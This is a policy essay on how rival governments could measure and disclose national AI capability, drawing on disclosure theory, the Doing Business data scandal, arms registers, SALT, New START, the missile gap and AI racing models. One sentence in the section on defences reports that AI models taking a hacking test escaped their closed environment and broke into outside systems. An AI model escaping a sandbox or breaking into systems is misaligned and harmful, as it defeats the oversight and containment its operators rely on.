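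Governments also want to attract investors. Saudi Arabia bought a series of advisory contracts from the World Bank, some on matters that counted towards its Doing Business ranking. A reputation for strength can also win allies and customers. When the US Commerce Secretary announced that American AI "dominates", he also warned against relying on foreign AI.

The best example of a country looking weaker than it is to avoid export controls comes from supercomputers. The United States put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its export blacklist in April 2021. That November, a Chinese team won a major computing prize for work on a new machine that had never appeared on the Top500 list. China later stopped reporting to the list. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, has linked this to American sanctions, which seem the most likely explanation.

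Fear of attack is another reason for secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear weapons work in secret, and inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

A government can want to look strong to one audience and weak to another. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein needed UN inspectors to believe that Iraq had no banned weapons, but he also wanted Iran to fear that it did. The Chinese government has a milder version of this problem, since claims that China has nearly caught up with the United States in AI please the public at home but help American officials argue for tighter export controls.

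### When silence gives a country away

Economic theory gives a reason for optimism. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people may voluntarily reveal the truth if others can check their claims and notice when they withhold information.

Suppose a country's capability is 100 (strong), 50 (medium) or 30 (weak), each equally likely. The country knows its own level and wants observers to estimate it as high as possible. It can prove its level at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. If it says nothing, observers estimate its capability as the average of the levels at which a country would stay silent.

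| Types that stay silent | What observers assume | Which type would rather reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, medium and weak | (100 + 50 + 30) ÷ 3 = 60 | Strong, since 100 is more than 60 |
| Medium and weak | (50 + 30) ÷ 2 = 40 | Medium, since 50 is more than 40 |
| Weak | 30 | None |

In the end only a weak country stays silent, so observers know it is weak. Nobody had to force any country to publish anything.

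Governments may not disclose their country's AI capability if proving it would do too much harm. Opening a data centre to inspectors, for example, may reveal trade secrets or show an enemy what to attack. Suppose a strong country gains 100 points from being recognised as strong and a medium country gains 50, but proof does 30 points of harm to either. The strong country still reveals its level, because the remaining 70 points are more than it could get by staying silent. The medium country would be left with 20, which is worse than being mistaken for a weak one. Medium and weak countries therefore both stay silent, and observers can't tell them apart. If proof does 80 points of harm, even the strong country stays silent.

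It also stops working when some countries want to look weak. Keep proof free, but suppose that half of all strong countries prefer to hide. Silence could now come from a hidden giant, and if medium and weak countries are silent too, observers' best estimate for a silent country is

(½ × 100 + 50 + 30) ÷ 2½ = 52

A medium country gains nothing by proving that it is at 50, so it stays silent. Observers can then no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness, and weak countries that stay silent benefit from being mistaken for stronger ones.

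A country that really is weak also has no convincing way to show it, because a test can prove only that the country has a model at least as good as its score, not that it has nothing better. Observers can learn from a country's silence only if they expected it to disclose something. Top500 had listed Chinese supercomputers for years, so people noticed when new ones stopped appearing, but nobody expects an announcement of a model they have never heard of.

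### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

Doing Business was an annual World Bank report that ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. China was 78th in the 2017 edition, and Chinese officials repeatedly complained that this rank did not reflect their reforms. In October 2017, the draft of the next edition put China 85th. China had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more.

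The timing was awkward because the Bank's leaders were asking member governments for more capital and needed China's support. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), Machen, Jones and colleagues at WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank, reconstructed what happened next. They reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank staff.

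A manager approved the report for printing on 16 October, with China ranked 85th. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how adding Hong Kong's data to China's would change the ranking. It would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this on 18 October for political reasons. Somebody then suggested using only the better of China's two cities, Beijing or Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

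On 19 October, managers on the Doing Business team looked for data points they could defend changing with the least damage to the rest of the report. They worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then advising Georgieva. They changed three data points, on starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. On legal rights, they scored China higher for a law whose effect experts disagreed about. These changes raised China's overall score by almost one point and its rank by seven places, to 78th. The Bank published the report on 31 October.

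Machen and colleagues concluded that the pressure came from the Bank's own leaders and said their findings did not imply improper conduct by Chinese officials. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings, according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021). The IMF's board kept her in the post.

The changes stayed hidden for more than two and a half years. Employees told the investigators that they had feared for their jobs, and team members raised their concerns with management only after Djankov left the Bank. They did so in June 2020, according to the World Bank. That August, the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) announced a pause in publication, a review of the last five editions and an internal audit. The reviews also found improper changes to the data for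 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business, saying that trust in its research was vital.

Its successor, Business Ready, first came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how easily firms deal with both in practice, but no overall ranking. It surveys thousands of firms, while Doing Business relied mainly on experts' answers about a standard imaginary company. A few judgement calls are less likely to change a result based on thousands of answers. Without an official ranking, a one-point change also no longer moves a country seven places. But the scores are public, so any newspaper can average them and print its own ranking.

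An AI indicator would have similar weak points. Deciding which tests to include or whether a model counts as notable takes judgement, and somebody under pressure could defend either choice.

### Defences and their limits

Keeping test questions secret is the most common defence against training models on them. Angulo and colleagues argue that it blocks only one of five routes by which a model can get an answer unfairly. The model may have read the document a question is based on, or news of an event it is supposed to predict. It may have practised on so many similar problems that it can follow a pattern instead of reasoning. It may also find the answer during the test, such as by looking online. In July 2026, AI models taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and broke into outside systems, although investigators disagree about whether the break-in gave them access to any answers.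 Secret questions also require both governments to trust whoever keeps them.

Agreeing on a fixed set of tests before anyone sees results prevents governments from picking the ones that flatter them, but developers then know exactly what to train for. OpenAI introduced the coding test SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Eighteen months later, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the test increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are the most likely to leak, so as a test ages, more of its useful information comes from its hardest questions. New questions would help, but someone would have to show that they were as difficult as the old ones. Otherwise, a change of test could look like a change in the gap between countries.

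Using several producers makes it harder for any one of them to distort the result. In Messing's study, a company that picked the best of 27 versions could gain 56 points when one AI judge with one prompt scored the answers, but only 32 when the scores were averaged across three judges and five prompts. But averaging works only if the producers make different mistakes. The two international scientific assessments would not help much, because both rely heavily on Epoch AI and Stanford. The governments would also have to agree in advance how to combine the results, or each could keep quoting the producer it liked best.

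Audits can examine the tests or the people who run them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing only the tasks with major flaws from five benchmarks changed scores enough to matter for rankings. For Doing Business, Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular outside audits, public data and keeping draft rankings within the team until the report was final. Keeping the draft within the team might have prevented the changes for China, since the pressure grew after the president's office saw it.

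Governments have filed false declarations even under arms treaties, so an AI audit would need access to more than a country's own paperwork. With enough access, an auditor could rerun a test on the model a country submitted and count the chips in a building it declared. Finding a better model or another building that the country kept secret would be much harder.

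## What arms registers and treaty data exchanges show

Rival governments have exchanged figures about their weapons for decades, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes under treaties that let inspectors check them. These exchanges show which figures rivals will share, how well others can check them, and how such arrangements fail.

| Arrangement | What it counts | Who supplies the figures | How others can check them |
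|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Exports and imports of major weapons | Governments, voluntarily | By comparing sellers' and buyers' reports |
| SIPRI's databases | Arms deliveries and military spending | An independent institute | By looking up its public sources |
| SALT | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | The United States, later both sides | By satellite |
| Vienna Document | Troops and major weapons | European and North American governments, plus Central Asia | By inspection |
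| New START | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | The United States and Russia | By inspection and satellite |

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 with weapons it had bought from many countries. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms, partly so that governments would notice such a build-up earlier. Each year the UN asks its members what they exported and imported in seven categories: tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Since 2003 states have also been able to report small arms. According to the UN disarmament office's circular *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (UNODA, 2026), the General Assembly decided in December 2025 to adjust the Register's scope again.

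Reporting is voluntary, and there are no inspections. The main check is to compare the seller's and buyer's reports of the same sale, since either can expose a gap in the other. Wezeman and Wezeman, in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, found a gap in the American report for 2022. It listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but other public sources showed at least 17 more delivered to Qatar, South Korea and India. The report therefore omitted more than a quarter of the known deliveries, although the United States had no obvious reason to hide them.

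More than 110 states a year reported in the early 2000s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted only 39 for 2020. Participation rose to about 70 in 2023 and fell to 65 in 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

These numbers make the decline look worse than it was. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* links the decline to a fall in "nil returns", which are reports from countries that had traded no major weapons. Most of the largest exporters kept reporting, and UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the global arms trade by volume. A register of AI chips could be useful with even fewer members, because the United States and China received more than four-fifths of the compute added since 2022.

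A bigger weakness is that the Register mostly records trade. States may also report the weapons they own and those they make for themselves, but of the 70 that reported for 2022, only 12 gave their holdings and only four gave their domestic purchases. SIPRI (2026) found that China's arms imports fell by 72 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, as it designed and built more of its own weapons. China's forces were modernising during that time, but import figures alone would not have shown it. Trade figures for AI chips would likewise miss the chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market.

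### China's dispute over Taiwan

China reported to the Register from the start. The United States later began to include its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China. In November 1998, *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* (Deen, 1998) reported that China had withdrawn and would not return unless Washington left Taiwan off its list of buyers.

China did not report to the register for almost a decade. *UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China resumed reporting in 2007, after "a particular member state" stopped the practice. China Economic Review's *China to increase military transparency* gives the same explanation. China has mostly reported since. It was among the ten largest arms exporters in 2018–22, all of which except Russia reported for 2022.

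The compromise brought China's figures back into the Register but removed America's figures for Taiwan, even though American arms sales to Taiwan continued. This was probably a good trade for a confidence-building measure, since the Register regained a major exporter. Readers could still find the missing sales elsewhere, including in SIPRI's database.

Anyone compiling AI statistics by country would soon have to decide how to list Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. A table of chip production would need a row for Taiwan or a way to avoid one. The UN's AI panel avoided one by placing TSMC "in East Asia". Disputes over Taiwan can also stop talks on other subjects. In July 2024, China suspended arms control consultations with the United States over arms sales to the island (Thomas 2024, *US-China crisis as Beijing suspends arms control talks over Taiwan weapons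 sales*).

### Whether the Register built trust

UNODA says that "transparency builds trust" and that reporting can encourage restraint, but its description of the Register gives no example of a government that cancelled a purchase or calmed a crisis because of a report. The political scientist James Lebovic studied the Register's first ten years and found that democracies reported more readily than other states. Some of the apparent link between openness and trust may therefore come from which states choose to report.

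There is little sign that the Register has affected arms levels either. The volume of arms transfers in 2021–25 was the highest since the end of the cold war, and SIPRI considers conflicts and tensions the main reason many states buy weapons. Ukraine's imports rose about a hundredfold because Russia invaded it. The Register might have prevented some smaller build-ups that nobody can now identify, but it sets no limits, and a government that reports a large purchase has fully complied.

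The UN has also collected reports on military spending since 1980, with less success among the great powers. Wezeman and Wezeman found that by the end of 2023, the United States had not filed a report since the one for 2015, and China had not filed one since 2021. Readers therefore could not use the UN reports to compare the two countries' recent spending.

### SIPRI's arms transfer figures

SIPRI compiles its arms transfers database, which goes back to 1950, from newspapers, company reports, budgets, parliamentary records and the UN Register. SIPRI doesn't need governments to cooperate, although it relies on much of what they publish.

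To add up different weapons, SIPRI gives each type a "trend-indicator value", or TIV. It begins with weapons whose production cost is known, and places others on the scale by comparing their size, speed, range, electronics and age. A used weapon gets 40 percent of the value of a new one, or 66 percent if the seller has significantly refurbished it. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* gives these examples from 2021:

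| Delivery | Value of each (million TIV) | Number | Total (million TIV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Rafale fighters, France to Qatar | 55 | 6 | 330 |
| Used Centauro armoured vehicles, Italy to Jordan | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
| D-30 aircraft engines, Russia to China | 3 | 200 | 600 |

SIPRI valued each used Centauro at 0.9 million, which is 40 percent of the 2.25 million value of a new one. If SIPRI had judged that Italy had significantly refurbished the vehicles, each would have been worth about 1.5 million, and the delivery's total value would have been 65 percent higher, at 74 million.

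A TIV measures the equipment transferred rather than the price paid, so weapons given as aid count the same as weapons sold. But the scale assumes that prices roughly reflect military usefulness, so a $10 million aircraft counts twice as much as a $5 million one. SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* also points out that an F-16 counts the same in any air force, however well trained the pilots are. H100-equivalents have a similar limitation, since a chip counts the same whether or not its owner has good software for it.

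SIPRI handles changes of method more carefully than most producers of AI figures. When it adds a type of weapon or changes a valuation, it recalculates the whole series back to 1950, and it warns readers not to combine numbers from different editions. The databases of notable AI models and smuggled chips would be easier to use if their maintainers also recalculated past figures after every change.

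### How much China spends on its military

China publishes a defence budget every year, usually as a single total with little detail. For 2019 it was 1.2 trillion yuan, or $175 billion. Tian and Su (2021), in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, estimated that China actually spent 1.66 trillion yuan, or $240 billion, 37 percent more than the published budget.

| Source | Year | China's military spending |
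|---|---|---|
| China's official budget | 2019 | $175 billion |
| US Department of Defense | 2019 | $200 billion |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | 2018 | $225 billion |
| SIPRI, new method | 2019 | $240 billion |
| SIPRI, old method | 2019 | $261 billion |

SIPRI adds military activities that China pays for from other budgets, such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard's military work, soldiers' pensions, and some research and construction. The research estimate is especially uncertain. Readers can subtract any item they think doesn't belong, so the total is easier to debate than a single unexplained number.

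SIPRI's old estimate was $21 billion higher because its method dated from 1999. By 2019 China had probably moved some of the spending into its official budget, so SIPRI was counting it twice. Tian and Su dropped arms imports and the earnings of military-owned businesses from the estimate. Publishing a correction that lowered its estimate of China's military spending should make SIPRI's figures more credible in Beijing.

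Independent estimates have not ended the argument in Washington over China's military spending. A more recent comparison by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists an official Chinese figure of $220 billion, SIPRI's $318 billion, a Pentagon range of $330 billion to $450 billion, and a figure of $700 billion that has circulated in the US Senate. The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, though they don't all refer to the same year.

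SIPRI advises using its spending data to follow one country over time, and is more cautious about close comparisons between countries. Trends within a country also need careful interpretation. SIPRI (2026) estimates that in 2025 Chinese military spending rose by 7.4 percent to $336 billion while American spending fell by 7.5 percent to $954 billion. The American fall came mainly from a sharp drop in military aid, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor, so it does not mean that the United States cut its own forces by that much.

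China's military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, and SIPRI published estimates of it throughout. The estimates have not visibly slowed the increase. This is weak evidence against publishing them, because SIPRI can only inform governments, which may have built up their militaries faster or slower without the estimates.

### SALT and the agreed data base

For years after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, American negotiators supplied the figures for both sides. The Soviet delegation discussed its own missiles using American estimates and American names, such as SS-9, without officially confirming either. General Nikolai Ogarkov, a Soviet delegate, reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues.

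The talks between the United States and the Soviet Union could proceed because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The 1972 interim agreement banned both countries from starting to build more land-based launchers after 1 July that year, without stating how many either had. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means of verification, or to deliberately hide weapons from them.

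That was enough for a freeze, but SALT II set equal ceilings, and the Americans wanted the Soviet Union to say how many weapons it was starting from. The two governments signed an agreed data base together with the treaty on 18 June 1979:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine-based missiles | 656 | 950 |
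| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, reportedly said that handing over the SALT II figures repealed 400 years of Russian history. American intelligence already knew most of what the figures contained, but the exchange was useful mainly because both governments had accepted the same starting point and definitions. Anyone could calculate that the treaty's ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers would require the Soviet Union to remove 254 and the United States 33.

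Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators defined launchers by missile type. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as having them. At two Soviet sites, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked like silos for multiple-warhead ones, and the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. The rule overstated what some silos held, but both sides could check that it was being followed.

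SALT capped launchers, but both countries fitted more warheads to their missiles, and the number of warheads rose steeply during the 1970s. The US Senate never approved SALT II, although both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986. Relations still collapsed when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, six months after handing over the agreed data.

Rivals can negotiate before they agree on the facts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in SALT. They reached their first agreement using one side's estimates, and agreed on common figures only after ten years of talks. China and the United States could similarly begin with American estimates of Chinese computing power, as long as Beijing could check them privately and object to any it could not accept.

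### The Vienna Document

Under the Vienna Document, the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) send each other details of their forces and major weapons every year. The reports aren't public, so governments can share more than they would publish. The members include the United States, Russia and the Central Asian states, but not China. The document dates from 1990, and its current version from 2011.

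Members must also announce large exercises, usually those with 9,000 troops or more, at least 42 days ahead, and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. Each member must accept up to three inspections of its territory a year, as well as visits to check the information it has declared about its units.

The thresholds gave governments an incentive to stay below them. Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, just under the level for compulsory observation, but Western governments believed several times as many took part. A rule that made AI developers declare training runs above a certain size would invite similar behaviour, because a company could split a run into parts and describe them as separate projects.

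The document also lets a member ask another to explain unusual military activity, and requires a reply within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022, when Russian troops were gathering near its border. Russia didn't answer, and invaded about two weeks later. Because the rules required a reply, Russia's silence was easier to interpret, but the exchange didn't create trust or prevent the war.

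In 2023, 51 of the OSCE's 57 members took part in the annual exchange of military information. Wezeman and Wezeman list Russia's failure to report to the OSCE among the most important gaps in reporting that year. SIPRI still counted the Vienna Document as in force on 1 January 2026, but an exchange about European security is much less useful when the country the others most fear stops reporting.

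### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, had the most thorough exchange of the group. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Twice a year they exchanged full data on these forces, including their locations. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile moving to another base or leaving a factory. Every missile had its own identifying number.

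Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. A false declaration would therefore have been risky, even though inspectors saw only a small sample. By early 2023 the two governments had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

The first exchange showed that Russia was already within the warhead limit, with 1,537 deployed warheads against 1,800 for the United States, so it didn't have to reduce its total. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 and the United States 1,420. The treaty probably helped to keep both forces from growing, but it is hard to know how much, because a lack of money and ageing missiles also limited what Russia could deploy.

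The exchange continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021. But inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own data. At the end of 2025, SIPRI saw little sign that Russia, the United States and China were about to negotiate a replacement for New START, which expired in February 2026.

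Outside estimates now have to replace the official figures. SIPRI put deployed warheads in January 2026 at 1,770 for the United States and 1,796 for Russia. SIPRI counts weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so these numbers don't show that the two countries had exceeded the old limit. Anyone comparing the last official figures with the new estimates could easily mistake the change in counting for an arms build-up.

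SIPRI also finds that nuclear-armed states have become more secretive, partly because agreements with transparency measures have weakened. When an official exchange ends, independent researchers lose one of their best sources, so they can't fully replace it.

New START and the Vienna Document supplied useful information during periods of tension, but they did not stop relations from deteriorating. The exchanges broke down because of the war in Ukraine, when governments most needed reliable information. An AI exchange between China and the United States would probably be similarly vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan.

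### Missiles and models as things to count

Long-range missiles suit this kind of accounting because they are large, take years to develop and usually belong to governments, and their silos stay in one place. But a count of silos may not show what is in them. In 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, China, but the images could not show how many would ever hold missiles.

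*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many conclude that AI software will be very hard to monitor and that monitoring physical inputs, especially advanced chips, is more promising. In one of the more optimistic works, Baker argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if it focused on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance.

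| AI quantity | How countable it is | What a count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Fairly easy: fixed, few, and visible from above | Which chips are inside and what they are doing |
| Advanced chips | Possible: few factories make them, and each is a separate object | Smuggled chips, rented access and differences in software |
| Training runs | Difficult from outside: the owner has records of them | Runs that a company divides up or describes as something else |
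| Model weights | Hardly countable: they are files | Copies, stolen or legal |
| Capability | Measurable by testing, but not countable | Models and abilities that the developer keeps private |

Large data centres are the closest equivalent to missile silos, and Epoch AI can already estimate their power use from their cooling equipment. But data centres can be built much faster than silos. xAI says it built the original Colossus in 122 days, inside an existing factory. If two governments exchanged lists every six months, as under New START, a data centre of that size could be built between exchanges, so they would also need to notify each other of changes in the meantime.

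Chips are more like stored missiles or nuclear material than like missile silos. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so it would be possible to number and record them as they leave the factory. After that, they are easy to move and hide. Hatz notes that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for a detector to find. The scale of smuggling into China shows how much a register based on legal sales could miss.

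Data on AI compute would also go out of date faster than data on arms. Reports to the UN Register are due on 31 May and cover the previous calendar year. That delay matters little for warships, which last for decades, but the world's stock of AI compute recently grew by a factor of about 2.6 in a year. At that rate, a count made at the end of December would be a third too low by the end of May.

Chips also have many civilian uses. New START inspectors knew what an intercontinental missile was for, but the same AI chip can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or help design a drug, and can switch between these tasks in minutes. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, argues from an earlier missile treaty that verification would need technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Two governments could instead use a cruder rule, like SALT's type rule, and count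 every chip above a certain performance, whatever its owner said it was for. This would overstate the compute devoted to frontier AI, but the governments might agree on the total.

Access to data centres would be harder to arrange than access to a missile base. Most large American data centres belong to private companies, which have trade secrets and customers' data to protect. Governments would have to persuade or compel these companies to admit foreign inspectors, who would learn much more from a visit than the number of chips.

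Model weights have no good equivalent among weapons. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3-235B take up about 470 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the file without removing the original, so the owner's count stays the same while another country gains the model. Hatz reports a concern that such copying could undermine hardware-based controls, although running a large copied model for many users would still require many chips.

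Capability is even harder to declare. A missile's range stays roughly the same from one exchange to the next, but a developer can improve a model in that time with extra training, better tools or more computing time for each answer. Twice-yearly declarations would therefore often be out of date. They would add the most information about unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, but a rival couldn't use photographs to check for missing models as it can for missile silos.

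## Whether better information would ease a race

A government that overestimates a rival may build weapons it doesn't need, and the rival may then build more in reply. Accurate figures could in principle spare both countries the expense and the danger. The usual example, the American "missile gap" scare of 1957 to 1961, shows that an overestimate can feed a race, but the United States kept building after it learned that the gap did not exist. In formal models of technology races, accurate figures that reveal a close race can also make rivals less careful.

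### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Several weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) recounts. American analysts then had to guess how many missiles would follow. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review, gives their estimates:

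| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

The Soviet Union had deployed only four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Part of the drop between the first two estimates comes from a change of unit. According to an agency history, CIA (1975), analysts began to prioritize launchers over total missiles in late 1959, and one launcher can fire several missiles in turn.

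The American analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed them. The analysts reasonably argued that a failure to find missile bases in such a large and secretive country did not mean there were none. But this left them relying on what they thought Soviet leaders could build and would want. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about ICBMs, so the American error came partly from assumptions.

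The estimates were secret, but both critics and defenders of President Eisenhower used the general conclusions in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the missile gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he consistently misdescribed the trend.

Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits the breakthrough to the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. According to the September 1961 estimate, available as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), analysts had positively identified missile bases for the first time and had found that many suspected sites were empty. They had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. This better evidence had narrowed the disagreement, but the US Air Force still believed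 that there were about 50 launchers, twice the top of the agreed range.

The new evidence was less comforting for America's allies, because it supported earlier estimates that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

### The build-up continued

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so nearly all of the American build-up came after the country had corrected its overestimate of Soviet missiles. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara listed 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 bombers.

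The Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* says that Kennedy was surprised to discover, once in office, that America was ahead, and that he continued his planned build-up anyway. Day rejects the story that Kennedy knew nothing until he became president, but on either account, learning of the American lead did not stop the build-up.

McNamara's speech suggests one reason. He argued that the United States had to plan for "a worst plausible case" of both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions. A planner who thinks this way cares less about today's four missiles than about how many there could be in five years. The September 1961 estimate was worrying on that point because the analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers, and thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. The analysts expected 75 to 125 launchers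 by mid-1963. That forecast held up well. A later estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the number at 105 to 120 that October.

The correction may still have helped, even though the small force it showed was about to grow. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says that better evidence allowed policymakers to "shift gears", and without it Kennedy might have built even more missiles. But he had promised to close the gap, so announcing that it didn't exist would have been awkward.

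Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would not have helped start the American atomic bomb project had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

### A model in which a narrow gap is dangerous

The best-known argument against publishing the gap comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They model a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The teams could be companies or countries. The model uses three quantities:

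- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety effort, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds the other side winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 the other side's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, the other team's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

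Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The laggard therefore has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average, or it can cut just enough corners to win, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. It will let the leader win as long as

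s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*. The risk of disaster is what remains:

| Enmity (*e*) | Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |

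In the top row, a leader that raised its safety level to 0.5 would lose the race, because the laggard's payoff would be 0.25 if it let the leader win and nearly 0.3 if it overtook. The leader can reduce the risk from 60 to 20 percent if its lead doubles or enmity halves.

Δ can be calculated by dividing a lead in months by the number of months that full precautions would delay a project. If that delay were 20 months, a number invented for this example, a four-month lead would give a Δ of 0.2 and an eight-month lead would give 0.4. Most current estimates of China's lag run from about four to eight months. With enmity at 0.5, the risk in the model would be 60 percent for a four-month lead and 20 percent for an eight-month lead. If both governments believed the lead was four months, the leader in the model would take half the precautions it would take if they believed it was eight.

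### Whether hiding the gap is safer

Public indicators can also reveal a wide gap in capability, which lets the leader relax, so governments should not necessarily keep the gap secret. The right comparison is between the average risk when both sides know the gap and the average risk when each knows only its own capability.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for both cases. They draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, μ. Giving up all precautions is worth 1 point, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these risks:

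| Enmity | μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Publishing the gap makes the race safer on average in the top row, but more dangerous in two of the other rows. These results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that information increases risk, which is what the paper is often remembered for. Public information can be the safer option when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot.

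When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only if it is weak. A weak team is unlikely to win unless the other team is also weak, and it becomes much rarer for both to be weak as μ rises. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams take large risks if their capabilities are close.

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but it requires that teams not know even their own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Governments that can test their own companies' models now know much more, so their choice is between the last two columns.

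### When the leader might still lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the leader only a better chance:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

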